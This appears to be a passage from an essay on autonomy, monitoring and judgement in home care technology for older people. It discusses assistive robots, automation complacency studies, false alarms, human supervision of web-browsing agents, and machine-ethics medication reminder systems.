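- For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly preferred the fully autonomous robot or the one they had taught. Over a third raised concerns about security or trust, such as a stranger seeing their packages and possibly their address.
- For feeding the dog and playing board games with an ill mother, they most often put the robot they steered themselves first. They disagreed about second place, and 43% preferred the robot they had taught to the one with a remote operator. Some wanted a human involved at any cost to their own control, because feeding the dog by remote operator would be like hiring a pet sitter.
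- For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching their own medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves. They ranked the fully autonomous robot last.

These results are a reasonable source of hypotheses but a weak basis for designing care. The researchers recruited a convenience sample at an American university. Eighteen of the 21 participants were women, all were between 18 and 34, and nobody used a robot during the study. The researchers dropped two of the original eight tasks because participants had misunderstood them or made different assumptions.

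Whether a machine seems to carry out the user's intentions depends on who counts as the user. In the board game example, the participants imagined being the son or daughter who controls the robot, and nobody asked how the mother would feel about playing against it. In the 82-year-old woman's flat, the daughter chose the dispenser's settings and could feel that it carries out her intentions. To her mother, the same dispenser follows somebody else's program, and the daughter may be the third party.

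People can feel more or less control over a robot than they actually have. Some participants said that deciding to buy the robot would increase their sense of agency, even if a third party then operated it. Buying a robot does not help a person stop it, though it does make her responsible for it. Some ranked the robot they would steer themselves lower because they doubted they could steer it well. Yang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Collier, Narayan and Admoni in which more robot autonomy improved performance on a grasping task while users' sense of agency fell. A person who wants a cup to reach her mouth may have more control over whether it gets there with a robot that makes her feel less in control.

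Yang and colleagues cite research linking a greater sense of control to better physical and mental health in older adults. But feeling in control is a poor guide to safety, because someone who has taught a robot the wrong routine may feel fully in control while the robot carries it out.

### People who use assistive robots

Most of Yang and colleagues' participants could presumably water plants and fetch medicines themselves. People with severe motor impairments often cannot, and their alternative to a robot is usually another person. In *Granny and the robots*, an essay on the ethics of robot care for old people, Sharkey and Sharkey cite a case from a British parliamentary report in which a man in hospital had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half when his wife arrived. A nurse told her not to worry, because the staff would have changed the sheets. They suggest that someone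 like him would have a much greater sense of control if he could summon a robot wheelchair to take him to the toilet.

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, would say that this man had autonomy but not independence. He knew what he wanted but could not get it without a nurse's help. In such cases, a robot can provide this help without making any important choice for the person.

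*Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), a study of people with limited arm movement, cites earlier findings that people with motor impairments want more privacy and more time alone. They tend to welcome robots, especially when designers consider their needs and oversight is sufficient for them to feel secure. It is hard to give them both privacy and oversight if oversight means having a caregiver in the room.

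People's use of feeding robots shows how much they will let a machine do on its own. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports tests with nine able-bodied people and then eight people whose disabilities made it difficult to eat unaided. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia, also used the robot to feed himself at home. The developers concluded that it was safe, convenient and easy to use. Their tests are good evidence that people with severe impairments can operate such a robot, but they don't show that these people want it to do everything.

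Other research suggests that many users do not want full autonomy. Yang and colleagues cite studies of feeding robots and of a navigation aid for blind travellers in which users rejected it because they wanted control at certain points in the robot's movement. They also cite several works that found a preference for less autonomy when a robot helps with care, including *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* by Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that an autonomous feeding robot has to deal with users' different preferences and impairments, and with its own errors.

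This preference makes sense for eating. People like to choose their next bite and when it comes, and someone who can barely move her head cannot dodge a badly aimed fork. But she may not want to guide the fork the whole way, which could be slow and tiring with her limited movement. She can decide what she eats and when, and leave the fork's path to the robot, much as Sally leaves it to her robot to avoid the cat.

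### When the machine supervises the person

Sally's robot and the feeding robots carry out the user's wishes. A care system may also watch the person and act against her wishes. Sharkey and Sharkey expect this because robots that keep old people safe at home for longer will probably have to supervise them when nobody else is there.

Sharkey and Sharkey describe how a robot's powers could grow. It could recognise dangers, such as a cooker left on or an overflowing bath, and warn the person. If it can predict the danger, its makers could program it to prevent the accident by turning the cooker off. It might then gently restrain someone about to climb on a chair to reach a cupboard. Sharkey and Sharkey think restraining people to keep them from harm could be a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics". They also imagine smart homes that lock the door when a resident tries to leave, which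 could amount to imprisonment without trial.

The slope is a real danger only if accepting one of these powers makes it harder to refuse the next. A warning does not commit anyone to much, since the person can ignore it, but it matters who receives it. *The TECH@HOME study, a technological intervention to reduce caregiver burden*, a plan for a trial with people who have dementia, describes a kit that texts or phones a caregiver if a tap floods the room, if the person leaves home without notice, or if nobody opens the fridge for 24 hours. If the caregiver does not answer, it tries other numbers. Sorell and Draper prefer devices that alert the older person and let her decide whether to call for help, at least if she can make such decisions. Unlike the kit, these devices do not tell other people what she has been doing.

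Turning off the cooker is a bigger step, because the machine changes something without asking. If she can turn the ring back on, the design is opt-out, and she loses little more than a few minutes of cooking. If only her daughter can restore the power, it is a no-way-out design. Sorell and Draper accept a similar automatic action for floods. The system may cut off the water at once, but it should then ask the resident what to do next and turn to an outsider only if the resident is incapacitated.

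The more immediate problem with cooker switches may be that they work badly. *Fire risk and safety for people living with dementia at home*, a research review, reports that shut-off devices caused a gas leak in one case and blew fuses in others, which left some people eating cold meals. Three English fire services nevertheless recommend the devices for people with dementia. *Telecaregiving for Dementia*, another review, describes a test with five people and their caregivers, who did not find stove shut-offs or smart locks efficient. In another study, a gas cooker monitor had major technical faults and changed the look of the stove, and participants with dementia stopped using it. These studies are small, but they suggest that a device can restrict someone's cooking without making that person much safer.

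Restraint differs in kind from a warning or a shut-off. A person can relight a cooker, but a robot is not restraining her if she can free herself whenever she likes. The risk of a fall from the chair is also a poor reason to give a robot this power. Pulling at someone who is balancing on a chair could make her fall, and a robot dexterous enough to hold her gently could perhaps fetch the jar for her.

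Sorell and Draper argue that a care robot should put an older person's autonomy above her safety unless the likely harm is serious, because older people should be as free to take risks as anyone else. If she would rather be bruised for a week than stay in her chair or use a walker, the robot should let her get up, and she should be able to switch off its reminders about the walker. They admit that a fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90. But they set a high threshold for intervening, because almost anything a frail person does could end in a fall, and a robot that prevented every fall would have to keep her seated.

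Sharkey and Sharkey consider a harder case, in which an old person is about to walk into heavy traffic and a robot could stop her. Most people would want the robot to act. Sharkey and Sharkey say the difficulty is whether its sensors and software can be trusted to recognise danger. They also give the extreme case of a robot that takes high-calorie food away from a woman to keep her from becoming obese. Better sensors would not settle that case, because the robot would have no right to take her food even if it judged the calories correctly.

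The two cases also differ in what the person is likely to want. Someone who steps in front of a lorry has probably not seen it and would be grateful for help, and there is no time to ask her. A woman eating cake knows what she is eating, and any harm takes months or years, which leaves plenty of time for a doctor or a daughter to talk to her about it.

Their balcony example raises the opposite problem, a robot that is too obedient. Should a robot throw an old person off a balcony if she asks it to? Sorell and Draper say no, even if she has thought the request through, because the robot normally cannot tell whether she is competent to make it. A human helper who respected her autonomy would also refuse.

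Their conclusion is surely right, but their reason would also justify refusing harmless requests. A robot that cannot judge her competence when she asks to die cannot judge it when she asks for a second slice of cake. The refusal has to be justified by the fact that her death would be certain and irreversible. Nor does it justify robots that restrain people, because refusing to throw her off the balcony leaves her as free as she was before she owned the robot, while taking her food makes her less free than she would be without one.

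A machine with very little autonomy can also help people supervise someone closely. *Placing assistive technology and telecare in everyday practices of people with dementia*, an ethnographic study, describes a man whose local council gave him a GPS tracker. His daughter hoped it would let him go out when he wished and let her find him if he got lost. One day he left without telling her, and the call centre located him at a market where he often went for Caribbean food. She and the operator kept calling until he answered ten minutes later and said he had eaten lunch. She told him to come home, but he seems to have been on the bus already.

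The tracker only reported where he was. His daughter and the operator decided that he should come back, although he was somewhere he knew and had apparently managed lunch and the bus by himself. A ban on machines that act alone would not have protected him from that decision. Yet without the tracker, his daughter might have been more reluctant to let him go out at all.

### An override for a man with dementia

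Sharkey and Sharkey do not think supervision has to become authoritarian. As a counterexample, they cite a smart home that Orpwood and colleagues described in 2008. Its developers fitted it out for one man with dementia, recording his behaviour in detail and consulting his daughter and care workers at length.

If the resident left the cooker or a tap on for some time, the system turned it off, but he could override this. When he got out of bed at night, the toilet light came on and a voice suggested that he go there. If he went near the front door at night, he heard a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. The door stayed unlocked, and if he ignored the recording and left the flat, the system alerted care staff in the building. Sharkey and Sharkey report that his continence and sleep improved.

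This is good evidence that a home can intervene quite often and still let the resident overrule it. The cooker switch acted without anyone's approval, and he could undo what it did. But he was one man in a building with staff. The 82-year-old woman has no care worker nearby, so an unlocked door would be riskier for her. Better sleep and continence also don't measure autonomy, and Sharkey and Sharkey mention consulting the people around him but not the man himself.

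The recording is harder to judge than the cooker switch. It leaves him free to open the door, and a familiar voice may be the kindest way to reach someone who is confused at three in the morning. But if he believes his daughter is speaking to him, the recording works partly by misleading him.

### When mental capacity declines

For most of their argument, Sorell and Draper assume an older person who is physically frail but able to make her own decisions. They argue that forgetfulness alone is no reason to treat her differently, since many forgetful younger people run their own lives. The assumption holds less well as dementia progresses. Someone may still know what she wants for dinner when she can no longer tell whether the gas is on, and she may think more clearly in the morning than in the evening. Sharkey and Sharkey ask how far her control should depend on medical assessments of her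 capacity, but do not claim to have an answer.

An override can stop protecting the person at home even if nobody changes the system, because she may lose the ability to use it. *Views and experiences on the use of voice assistants* describes a man who had equipped his mother's house with smart switches, remote control of the gas, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, and cameras to check when her paid carers came, because she had long wanted to stay in her own home. By the time of the study, she had advanced dementia and could not operate any of it. She called Alexa "Thingy", tried to have conversations with it and got bored when it did not answer. She could not learn the wording that would turn on the television.

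Someone in her condition can no longer stop a device that she could once have stopped. A clearer button or a simpler command might delay this, but not indefinitely. If her son takes over the decisions, he has to make them on her behalf, and a feature that gives him more control does not give her any.

Her situation also shows that a person may keep some autonomy after she can no longer work the controls. She had wanted to stay at home, and the equipment may have helped her do so. On that view, her son was carrying out her plan for her life. The argument is weaker for devices that serve him more than her, or that she would have refused if he had asked her earlier.

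Consent given in advance is less helpful if the person later resists. Suppose the 82-year-old woman agrees today that the door may lock at night if she ever develops dementia, and three years later she stands in front of it in her coat, upset and pulling at the handle. Her earlier decision was better informed, but she now has to live behind the locked door and may not remember agreeing to it.

The need to avoid distress makes consent even harder. *Are Smart Homes Adequate for Older Adults with Dementia?* cites advice from Orpwood and colleagues that sensors for people with dementia should be unobtrusive, to reduce confusion and anxiety. That is sensible, but people can easily forget a sensor they don't notice. Sharkey and Sharkey warn that someone with Alzheimer's disease would probably forget that a robot was monitoring her and behave as if she were alone. They suggest that a robot should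 ask permission before monitoring someone and show clearly when it is doing so. But those repeated requests and signals could make some people with dementia anxious, which unobtrusive sensors are meant to avoid.

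## Monitoring: whether people keep watching a system that usually works

Unobtrusive sensors may make a person with dementia less anxious, but her relatives and care workers can also forget the sensors are there. They have little reason to check a system that works quietly in the background, and checking seems less necessary with each month that passes without trouble.

Monitoring means following what a system does closely enough to notice when something goes wrong. It requires behaviour that a person can see, and someone who pays attention to it and understands it correctly. Monitoring of the pill dispenser in the 82-year-old woman's flat could fail in any of these ways. If the app reports a dose without showing which tablet came out, her daughter can't check that it was the right one. If the app does show the tablet, the daughter may have stopped opening it. Or she may read that the dose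 is late and assume that her mother has slept in, when a drawer has jammed.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the problem of attention, mainly in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave the operators whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators usually end up watching the automatic controls and taking over when these fail.

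Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. She concluded that an alarm has to do the monitoring. Somebody must then notice if the alarm stops working, and operators will not check it properly if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

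The operator may also be unable to tell whether the machine is right. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than a person, and then asks a person to confirm that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and faster, the operator cannot check its decisions one by one and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. People who wear automated insulin pumps, for example, cannot recalculate a dose every five minutes, but they can see whether their glucose is in range.

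Bainbridge warned, however, that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it is too late. If a boiler is slowly losing power, the thermostat can keep the living room at 20°C by running the boiler for longer, so the owner sees nothing wrong until the first very cold night. Similarly, an insulin algorithm could direct the pump to deliver more insulin as a tube became partly blocked, and the glucose reading might look normal for a while. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously and also monitor for unusual changes. A thermostat could do this by reporting a sharp rise in the boiler's running time.

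She also knew of a plant where managers had to be there at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She considered monitoring one of the worst types of job because it was very boring but carried great responsibility, and the daughter does it unpaid, between other things.

### Experiments on complacency

Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has usually been right. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested whether people become complacent more easily when a machine's reliability never changes. They gave 24 adults three tasks at once in a computer flight simulation. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored four meters for them.

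Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer on one of the meters drifted from its normal position. The software usually detected and corrected the drift. When it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

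In one group, the software's reliability stayed the same. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for half of these people and 9 of the 16 for the other half. In the other group, the software switched between these two levels every ten minutes. After 40 minutes, the group with the varying software was catching more than 80% of the malfunctions that the software missed, while detection in the constant group remained low. When the researchers shut the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up with the other group.

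Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this. They thought that people form a fixed opinion of a consistent machine early and stop revising it, but keep revising their opinion of a machine that keeps changing.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is the best-known version of this work and covers two experiments with 40 people. It probably includes the 1992 experiment, since the designs match, so the two publications should not count as independent confirmation. When people had other work, they monitored badly, and the difference in detection between constant and varying reliability was substantial after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference.

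In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, software took over a whole task and occasionally made small errors. Participants had to remember any errors they saw and report them at the end of a ten-minute block. They reported 50% of the errors in the joystick task, 40% in the meter task and 25% in the fuel task. These percentages are rough because only six people supervised each task, and some may have noticed errors and forgotten them.

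### Taking over after a failure

Noticing a failure only helps if the person understands the situation well enough to respond. Researchers call this understanding "situation awareness", which means perceiving what is happening, knowing what it means and anticipating what will happen next. People who only supervise a machine tend to lose situation awareness and then perform worse when they have to take over, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

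In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that helps people make decisions. After the program failed, they took longer to decide for themselves, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program was working. This suggests that a medium degree of automation might be the best compromise, because it saves work and keeps the person involved. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, which cites the experiment, few studies had tested this idea systematically, and their results were mixed.

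A person can also watch a machine attentively and still misunderstand what it is doing. SA Technologies' slides on automation list the Airbus A320 that crashed while approaching Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the automation was following its instructions, and the crew needed to know which kind they had given it. Household devices also have modes, and someone who forgets that the heating is set to "away" may watch the temperature fall all evening and conclude that the boiler has broken.

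Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone responding to an alarm has no such time to prepare. If a pill dispenser fails while the daughter who oversees it is in a meeting, she has to find out whether her mother has eaten and which tablets she has already taken before she can safely do anything.

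Short periods of automation may not cause a lasting loss of performance. In the 1992 experiment on whole tasks, Parasuraman and colleagues found none when participants took back control after ten minutes, but they warned that longer periods might be different. Bainbridge would expect a loss, since skills deteriorate when people do not use them. This is a risk for anyone who has to dose insulin by hand after a pump fails.

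*From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review by Endsley, calls the general pattern an "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more autonomous and more reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed. This does not make reliable machines more dangerous overall. A machine that fails once a year with nobody watching leaves as many failures uncaught as one that fails ten times a year with people catching nine. It also saves its owner a lot of work, but its makers cannot count on the owner to catch its one failure.

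### How far the results carry over to a home

Participants in laboratory experiments sit at a screen, know that someone is measuring their performance and see failures every few minutes, whereas a pill dispenser at home might fail twice a year. We can't use these experiments to predict how much less often a daughter will check her parent's dispenser over time, but rarer failures probably won't make her check it more.

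The result about competing tasks probably applies best to household systems. People monitored the meters well when they had nothing else to do, but most household machines are meant to let people do something else. In Formosa's example, Sally could not read her novel if she had to watch the robot make her tea.

The half-hour limit on attention matters less in the home, because household monitoring mostly consists of glances, which do not tire anyone. People instead forget to look, or lose the habit when they no longer have another reason to. For example, a man who turns down the heating every night also sees the temperature, but once the thermostat does this automatically, he may not read it for weeks.

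People also have more time to correct errors at home than in a cockpit. A participant in the simulation had ten seconds to respond, whereas a family can correct a wrong grocery order that afternoon. People also notice a cold room without a reminder, but this protects them only from failures they can feel. Missing a blood-pressure tablet may cause no symptoms that day, and a person with dementia may feel cold without connecting it to the heating.

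The experiments may also overestimate how well people monitor software at home. Every participant knew that catching the software's mistakes was part of the job, but families seldom assign that job to anyone.

### A window that opens for no apparent reason

Watching a system does little good if a person cannot tell normal behaviour from a fault. *Breaching the Future* (Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues, 2019) explored this with a fictional character, Donald, whose smart home opens the windows to regulate the temperature. The system does not tell him what it takes into account, so the windows seem to him to open at random. The researchers presented this story, along with happier and unhappier versions of life in the same house, to 32 people in two workshops.

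One participant, referred to as David, would have been happy with windows that opened when he would have opened them himself. If they seemed to open at random, he thought the system was faulty. Sarah guessed that it was working, because the windows were presumably opening when it was too hot. David then asked who decided what was too hot for Donald.

Donald can see the window, but he has no rule to check it against, such as that the windows open when it is above 24°C indoors and cooler outside. Without such a rule, he cannot tell a broken sensor from a sensible response to stale air or a setting he has forgotten. After a few weeks he will probably stop wondering about it, and when a fault opens the window on a January night, he may assume the system is working normally.

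This argument is about an imaginary house, and the workshops give it only limited support. Twenty of the participants were university staff who came for free pizza, and the other 12 were visitors to a technology festival. At first they often dismissed Donald's problems as technical limitations that someone would eventually fix, and they began to worry only when they imagined the system in their own homes. Their comments are good evidence of what people expect from a house, but much weaker evidence of how they would behave after living in one like Donald's for a year.

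The participants did not want to know everything about how the house worked. When one of them asked who would live in a house they could not understand, Megan replied that her own house was too cold and she didn't know why. John said most people don't know how a gas boiler works, but Harry said they do understand the thermostat "because it is really simple".

If a room is at 17°C and a dial thermostat is set to 21°C, something is wrong with the heating. The same reading is harder to interpret with a learning thermostat, which may have inferred that the occupants like a cool bedroom or that everyone has gone out. Yang and Newman, cited by Nilsson and colleagues, found that users of Google's Nest thermostat often had difficulty understanding its behaviour. These people were using a real product, so the finding is better evidence than the case of Donald's windows. An owner who doesn't understand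 the thermostat can still turn up the heat when he is cold, but he is then correcting the temperature without checking the schedule that produced it, so the problem may recur.

An agent that picks electricity tariffs would be harder to monitor than either device. The bill shows what the household paid, but not what it would have paid on the tariffs the agent rejected. Unless the agent also shows those amounts, someone could read every bill carefully and never discover that the agent had made a poor choice.

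Better displays might revive people's attention, at least for a while. *A Design Philosophy for Agents in the Smart Home* (Seymour, 2020) describes a trial in which three households spent six weeks with a display of the data their devices sent to companies. Family members discussed it, and their questions moved from where the data went to why anyone needed it. This is encouraging, but the display concerned privacy, and the researchers had told the households to keep track of it. The trial also did not test whether they would still be looking at the display months later.

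### Alarms in care

Bainbridge proposed alarms as a remedy for weak attention, and care systems depend heavily on them. If a mat under the mattress can alert a daughter when her mother's bed has been empty for too long, she doesn't have to watch her mother sleep, but she still has to respond to the alert.

Even an accurate sensor will produce mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare. Suppose the 82-year-old woman sits down 50 times a day, and a fall detector correctly ignores 99.8% of these movements but mistakes one in 500 for a fall. Over six months she sits down about 9,100 times, so the detector raises about 18 false alarms. If she falls once in that period and the detector catches it, only one alarm in 19 is real.

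These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any rare emergency. The first time the alarm goes off, the daughter may drive over and find her mother sitting in an armchair. By the sixth false alarm she will probably phone first, which is reasonable, and by the fifteenth she may finish her meeting before checking. A care worker with 40 such clients would get about four false alarms a day and a real fall every four or five days, so he would have even more reason to assume that the next alarm was false.

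Manufacturers can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more falls. They may be tempted to go too far, because customers complain about alarms that wake them at night, while the company may never hear about a missed fall. Adding more sensors does not necessarily solve the problem. Bainbridge warned that a growing number of flashing red lights would confuse operators.

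Telling the daughter what triggered the alarm may help more. "No movement in the bathroom for 40 minutes" gives her something to judge, since she may know that her mother takes long baths. If she could also speak to her mother through the device, she could settle many cases within a minute. Both measures make false alarms quicker to check, though neither makes the detector more accurate. People are more likely to keep checking if it takes a minute than if it takes a drive across town.

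The family also cannot tell from a detector's silence whether nothing has happened or its battery is flat. Bainbridge suggested "alarms on alarms" for events that people must notice quickly. In a home, each detector could send a signal to the care company's computer every hour, and the computer could alert someone if a signal did not arrive. A daily message confirming that everything is fine would be a poor substitute, because the daughter would soon stop reading it and might not notice the day it failed to come.

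### Supervising software agents

A software agent that shops or fills in forms can show its user every click, so hidden behaviour is seldom the obstacle to oversight. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how well people supervise such an agent on websites built to include 16 kinds of dark pattern, which are designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box or a condition hidden in small print. Participants completed some tasks themselves. For others, they watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. They could pause the recording or skip ahead to show that they disagreed, and the researchers counted letting it play as approval.

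The table shows how often people avoided the manipulation in some of the tasks.

| Dark pattern | Working alone | Supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Claims about what other people buy | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

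Supervision gave better results than working alone on ten of the 16 patterns, the same on four and worse on two. Tang and colleagues write that people did better in 14 tasks, apparently counting the four ties as improvements. Judging by the percentages, probably no more than about a dozen people did each task in each condition, so small differences mean little. The large improvement on default settings is more convincing.

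People achieved this without watching especially well. They mostly accepted the agent's choices and intervened when it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They then often stopped the task altogether, which avoided the manipulation even if they had not noticed it. When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, people answered "no" 66% of the time when supervising the agent, compared with 59% when working alone.

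Several participants looked only at what the agent was looking at. One said that the agent had clicked on a product for them and "I did not even see other ones". Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then returned to the website and decided they might be too small. Thirteen participants had to guess the agent's reasons, for instance that it had picked the cheapest item. They were in much the same position as Sarah with the windows. People who come up with a plausible guess may see no need to check further.

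Participants in the study almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. The study therefore does not show approval fatigue, a common worry about agents, in which people approve requests without reading them because there are too many. But participants faced few such requests, in a single session, with a researcher present. Someone whose grocery agent asks about each of 30 items every week has much more reason to start pressing "yes" automatically. Tang and colleagues warn that confirmations can become "blind approvals" if the agent does not show what it considered.

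Operator is also an old agent by the standards of late 2026. A better agent would make fewer odd moves, but odd moves were what prompted these participants to step in. If a newer agent scrolls smoothly through the terms and conditions and then accepts a bad term, its supervisor may have no cue to intervene.

### Is it sensible to check less?

Checking a reliable system less often may not be a failing. People have limited time, and checking a dependable dispenser as often as an erratic one wastes some of it. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much time and effort it takes, how likely an error is, and how much harm the check would prevent. On this view, the daughter who opens the app less often after a year without errors is acting on what she has learned about the dispenser's reliability.

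The objection holds for many household machines. Nobody needs to inspect a robot vacuum's route if they can see the floor is clean. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions himself and had to check the computer as well. NASA's manual for classifying aviation incidents, quoted by Parasuraman and colleagues, defines complacency as a lack of vigilance based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". By that definition, someone who checks less because the evidence supports it is not complacent.

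The experiments give some reason to doubt that people adjust their checking so sensibly. If they did, participants whose software missed 7 of 16 malfunctions should have watched it much more closely than those whose software missed 2. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between them, and the people with the unreliable software also detected failures poorly. However, each subgroup probably had only about six people, too few to rule out a moderate difference. The researchers had also told everyone to focus on other tasks, so participants neglected the meters partly because they were following instructions.

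A stronger reply is that people often do not know how reliable a machine has been. The daughter has not noticed a fault in the dispenser all year, so she thinks there has not been one. If she checks it less, she will notice fewer faults, and her confidence will grow whether or not it is justified. A glucose sensor or a cold living room corrects this kind of mistake because it provides evidence without anyone deciding to look. The daughter could get evidence about the dispenser by counting the remaining tablets once a month.

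Past reliability is also a poor guide once conditions change. The dispenser may release the right tablets for 300 days and the wrong ones on the 301st because the doctor has changed the prescription. A software update or a hospital stay could have the same effect. It makes sense for the daughter to check rarely during an uneventful month and carefully in the week after any such change. But she can do this only if she knows that something has changed, and the two people most likely to know, the doctor and her mother, don't have the app.

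## Judgement: what is lost when no person weighs the case

When the daughter does open the app, it may show that her mother has not taken her evening tablet. In that case the monitoring has worked, but somebody still has to decide whether the missed tablet matters and what to do about it.

Judgement means deciding what matters in a particular case and how to act on it. Detecting an error is a narrower task that needs only a standard and a way to compare events with it. If a patient is prescribed one tablet at eight o'clock and it is still in the cup at nine, a dispenser can detect the difference. It takes judgement to decide whether the patient has made a mistake, the doctor has, or nobody has.

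### A refused tablet

If the 82-year-old woman decides not to take her blood-pressure tablet, a carer in the room might notice that she is pale, has left her dinner or has been crying. He would probably ask her why. He might then consider how much one missed dose matters, whether she understands the risk, how she reacts when people press her, and whether to phone the doctor tonight or in the morning.

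The dispenser records much less, only that it released the tablet at eight, that it has played two reminders, and that nobody has lifted the cup. It may not even distinguish refusing from forgetting. All five of the reasons below would leave the same record.

| Why the tablet is still in the cup | What a carer might notice | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| She has felt dizzy since the morning | She holds on to the furniture | Ask a doctor or pharmacist before she takes it |
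| She thinks she has already taken it | She says so, but today's compartment was full until eight | Show her the cup and explain |
| She believes it makes her get up at night | She asks what it will do to her sleep | Ask the doctor whether she can take it in the morning |
| She resents the dispenser | She takes tablets from her handbag without complaint | Talk to her and her daughter about the dispenser |
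| She has suddenly become confused | She doesn't know what day it is | Get medical help tonight, because she may be ill |

More equipment would distinguish some of these cases. A blood-pressure cuff might explain the dizziness, and a voice assistant could ask about her sleep. But designers have to anticipate a reason before they can add a sensor for it, whereas a carer can follow up something nobody expected, such as a neighbour's pills on the kitchen table.

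### Programming a machine to weigh duties

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, pioneers of machine ethics, tried to give machines some of this judgement. Misselhorn describes their first program, Jeremy, which they built with Chris Armen and named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. For each possible action, the user entered how much pleasure or suffering it would cause each person, on a scale from −2 to 2, and how likely this was. Jeremy then calculated which action had the best balance of pleasure over suffering. The user could easily bias the result by underestimating other people's suffering.

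The Andersons came to doubt utilitarianism, partly because it can be unfair, and turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross. He held that people have several duties, each binding unless a weightier one conflicts with it. For care, the Andersons used three of these duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harming her and do her good.

Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, understands the consequences and risks only mild complications. Accepting the refusal scores +2 for autonomy, −1 for avoiding harm and −1 for doing good. Continuing to persuade the patient scores −1, +1 and +1. The totals are 0 for accepting and 1 for persuading, so a nurse who followed them would keep pressing a competent patient to act against her religion. The Andersons instead let ethics experts decide such cases and had software infer a principle from their decisions. From four cases, the software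 found a principle that matched the experts' decisions in the other 14. This is an impressive result from so few examples, but it doesn't show that the experts were right.

The Andersons' reminder system, EthEl, applies this approach to medicines. A doctor or nurse enters when the patient should take a drug, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, when that harm would occur, and the greatest benefit of taking it. As time passes, EthEl recalculates how far each duty favours reminding the patient, or notifying a relative or medical service. The Andersons installed the procedure in Nao, a 58-centimetre-tall humanoid robot that could bring the medicine to a patient. In Scientific American, they imagine a robot deciding which of two care-home residents gets the television remote.

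A later version of the rule compares actions by the difference between their scores. One action is preferable to another if it is at least 1 point better at avoiding harm or at least 3 points better at doing good. It is also preferable if it is worse by no more than 1 point at avoiding harm, 3 points at doing good and 1 point at respecting autonomy. The following scores are invented, but they lead to the decisions that Misselhorn reports.

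| Effect of skipping the medicine | Score for staying silent | Score for notifying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some harm | −1 on avoiding harm | +1 on avoiding harm | Notify, because the difference of 2 reaches the threshold of 1 |
| No harm, small benefit lost | −1 on doing good | +1 on doing good | Stay silent, because the difference of 2 is below the threshold of 3 |
| No harm, large benefit lost | −2 on doing good | +2 on doing good | Notify, because the difference of 4 reaches the threshold of 3 |

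This is better than phoning somebody after every third refusal, because the response depends on what is at stake. The main difficulty is that EthEl's inputs include the harm of missing the tablet, but nobody has entered the harm of taking it while dizzy. As the evening goes on, the calculation increasingly favours reminding the woman, even if leaving the tablet was sensible.

Misselhorn objects that the rule weighs values the same way for everyone. She doubts that ethics experts have the authority to set the weights, since reasonable people can agree on the facts and still weigh them differently. The Andersons and others have since tried to include public opinion through crowdsourcing. Misselhorn replies that this would only add the majority's view to the experts' and would still leave out the patient's.

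### The Utilibot and the moral avatar

Christopher Cloos's Utilibot, a robot he proposed in 2005, might handle the dizziness better. It would serve one person and choose the action it expected to most benefit her health and well-being. She would fill in a questionnaire about her illnesses, medicines and habits, and a wearable sensor would measure her pulse, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen. The software would learn how changes in the home affect these readings. If her blood pressure was already low, the robot could have a reason not to urge her to take the tablet. It could also look for signs of a heart attack, ask about chest pain and call for help.

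The main objection is that sensor readings miss much of what matters to a person. A woman may want to skip a tablet so that she can drink wine at her granddaughter's birthday party, and no sensor measures how much the evening is worth to her. She may also object to being monitored, since the Utilibot needs a constant supply of intimate data. Misselhorn points out that its design does not address privacy at all.

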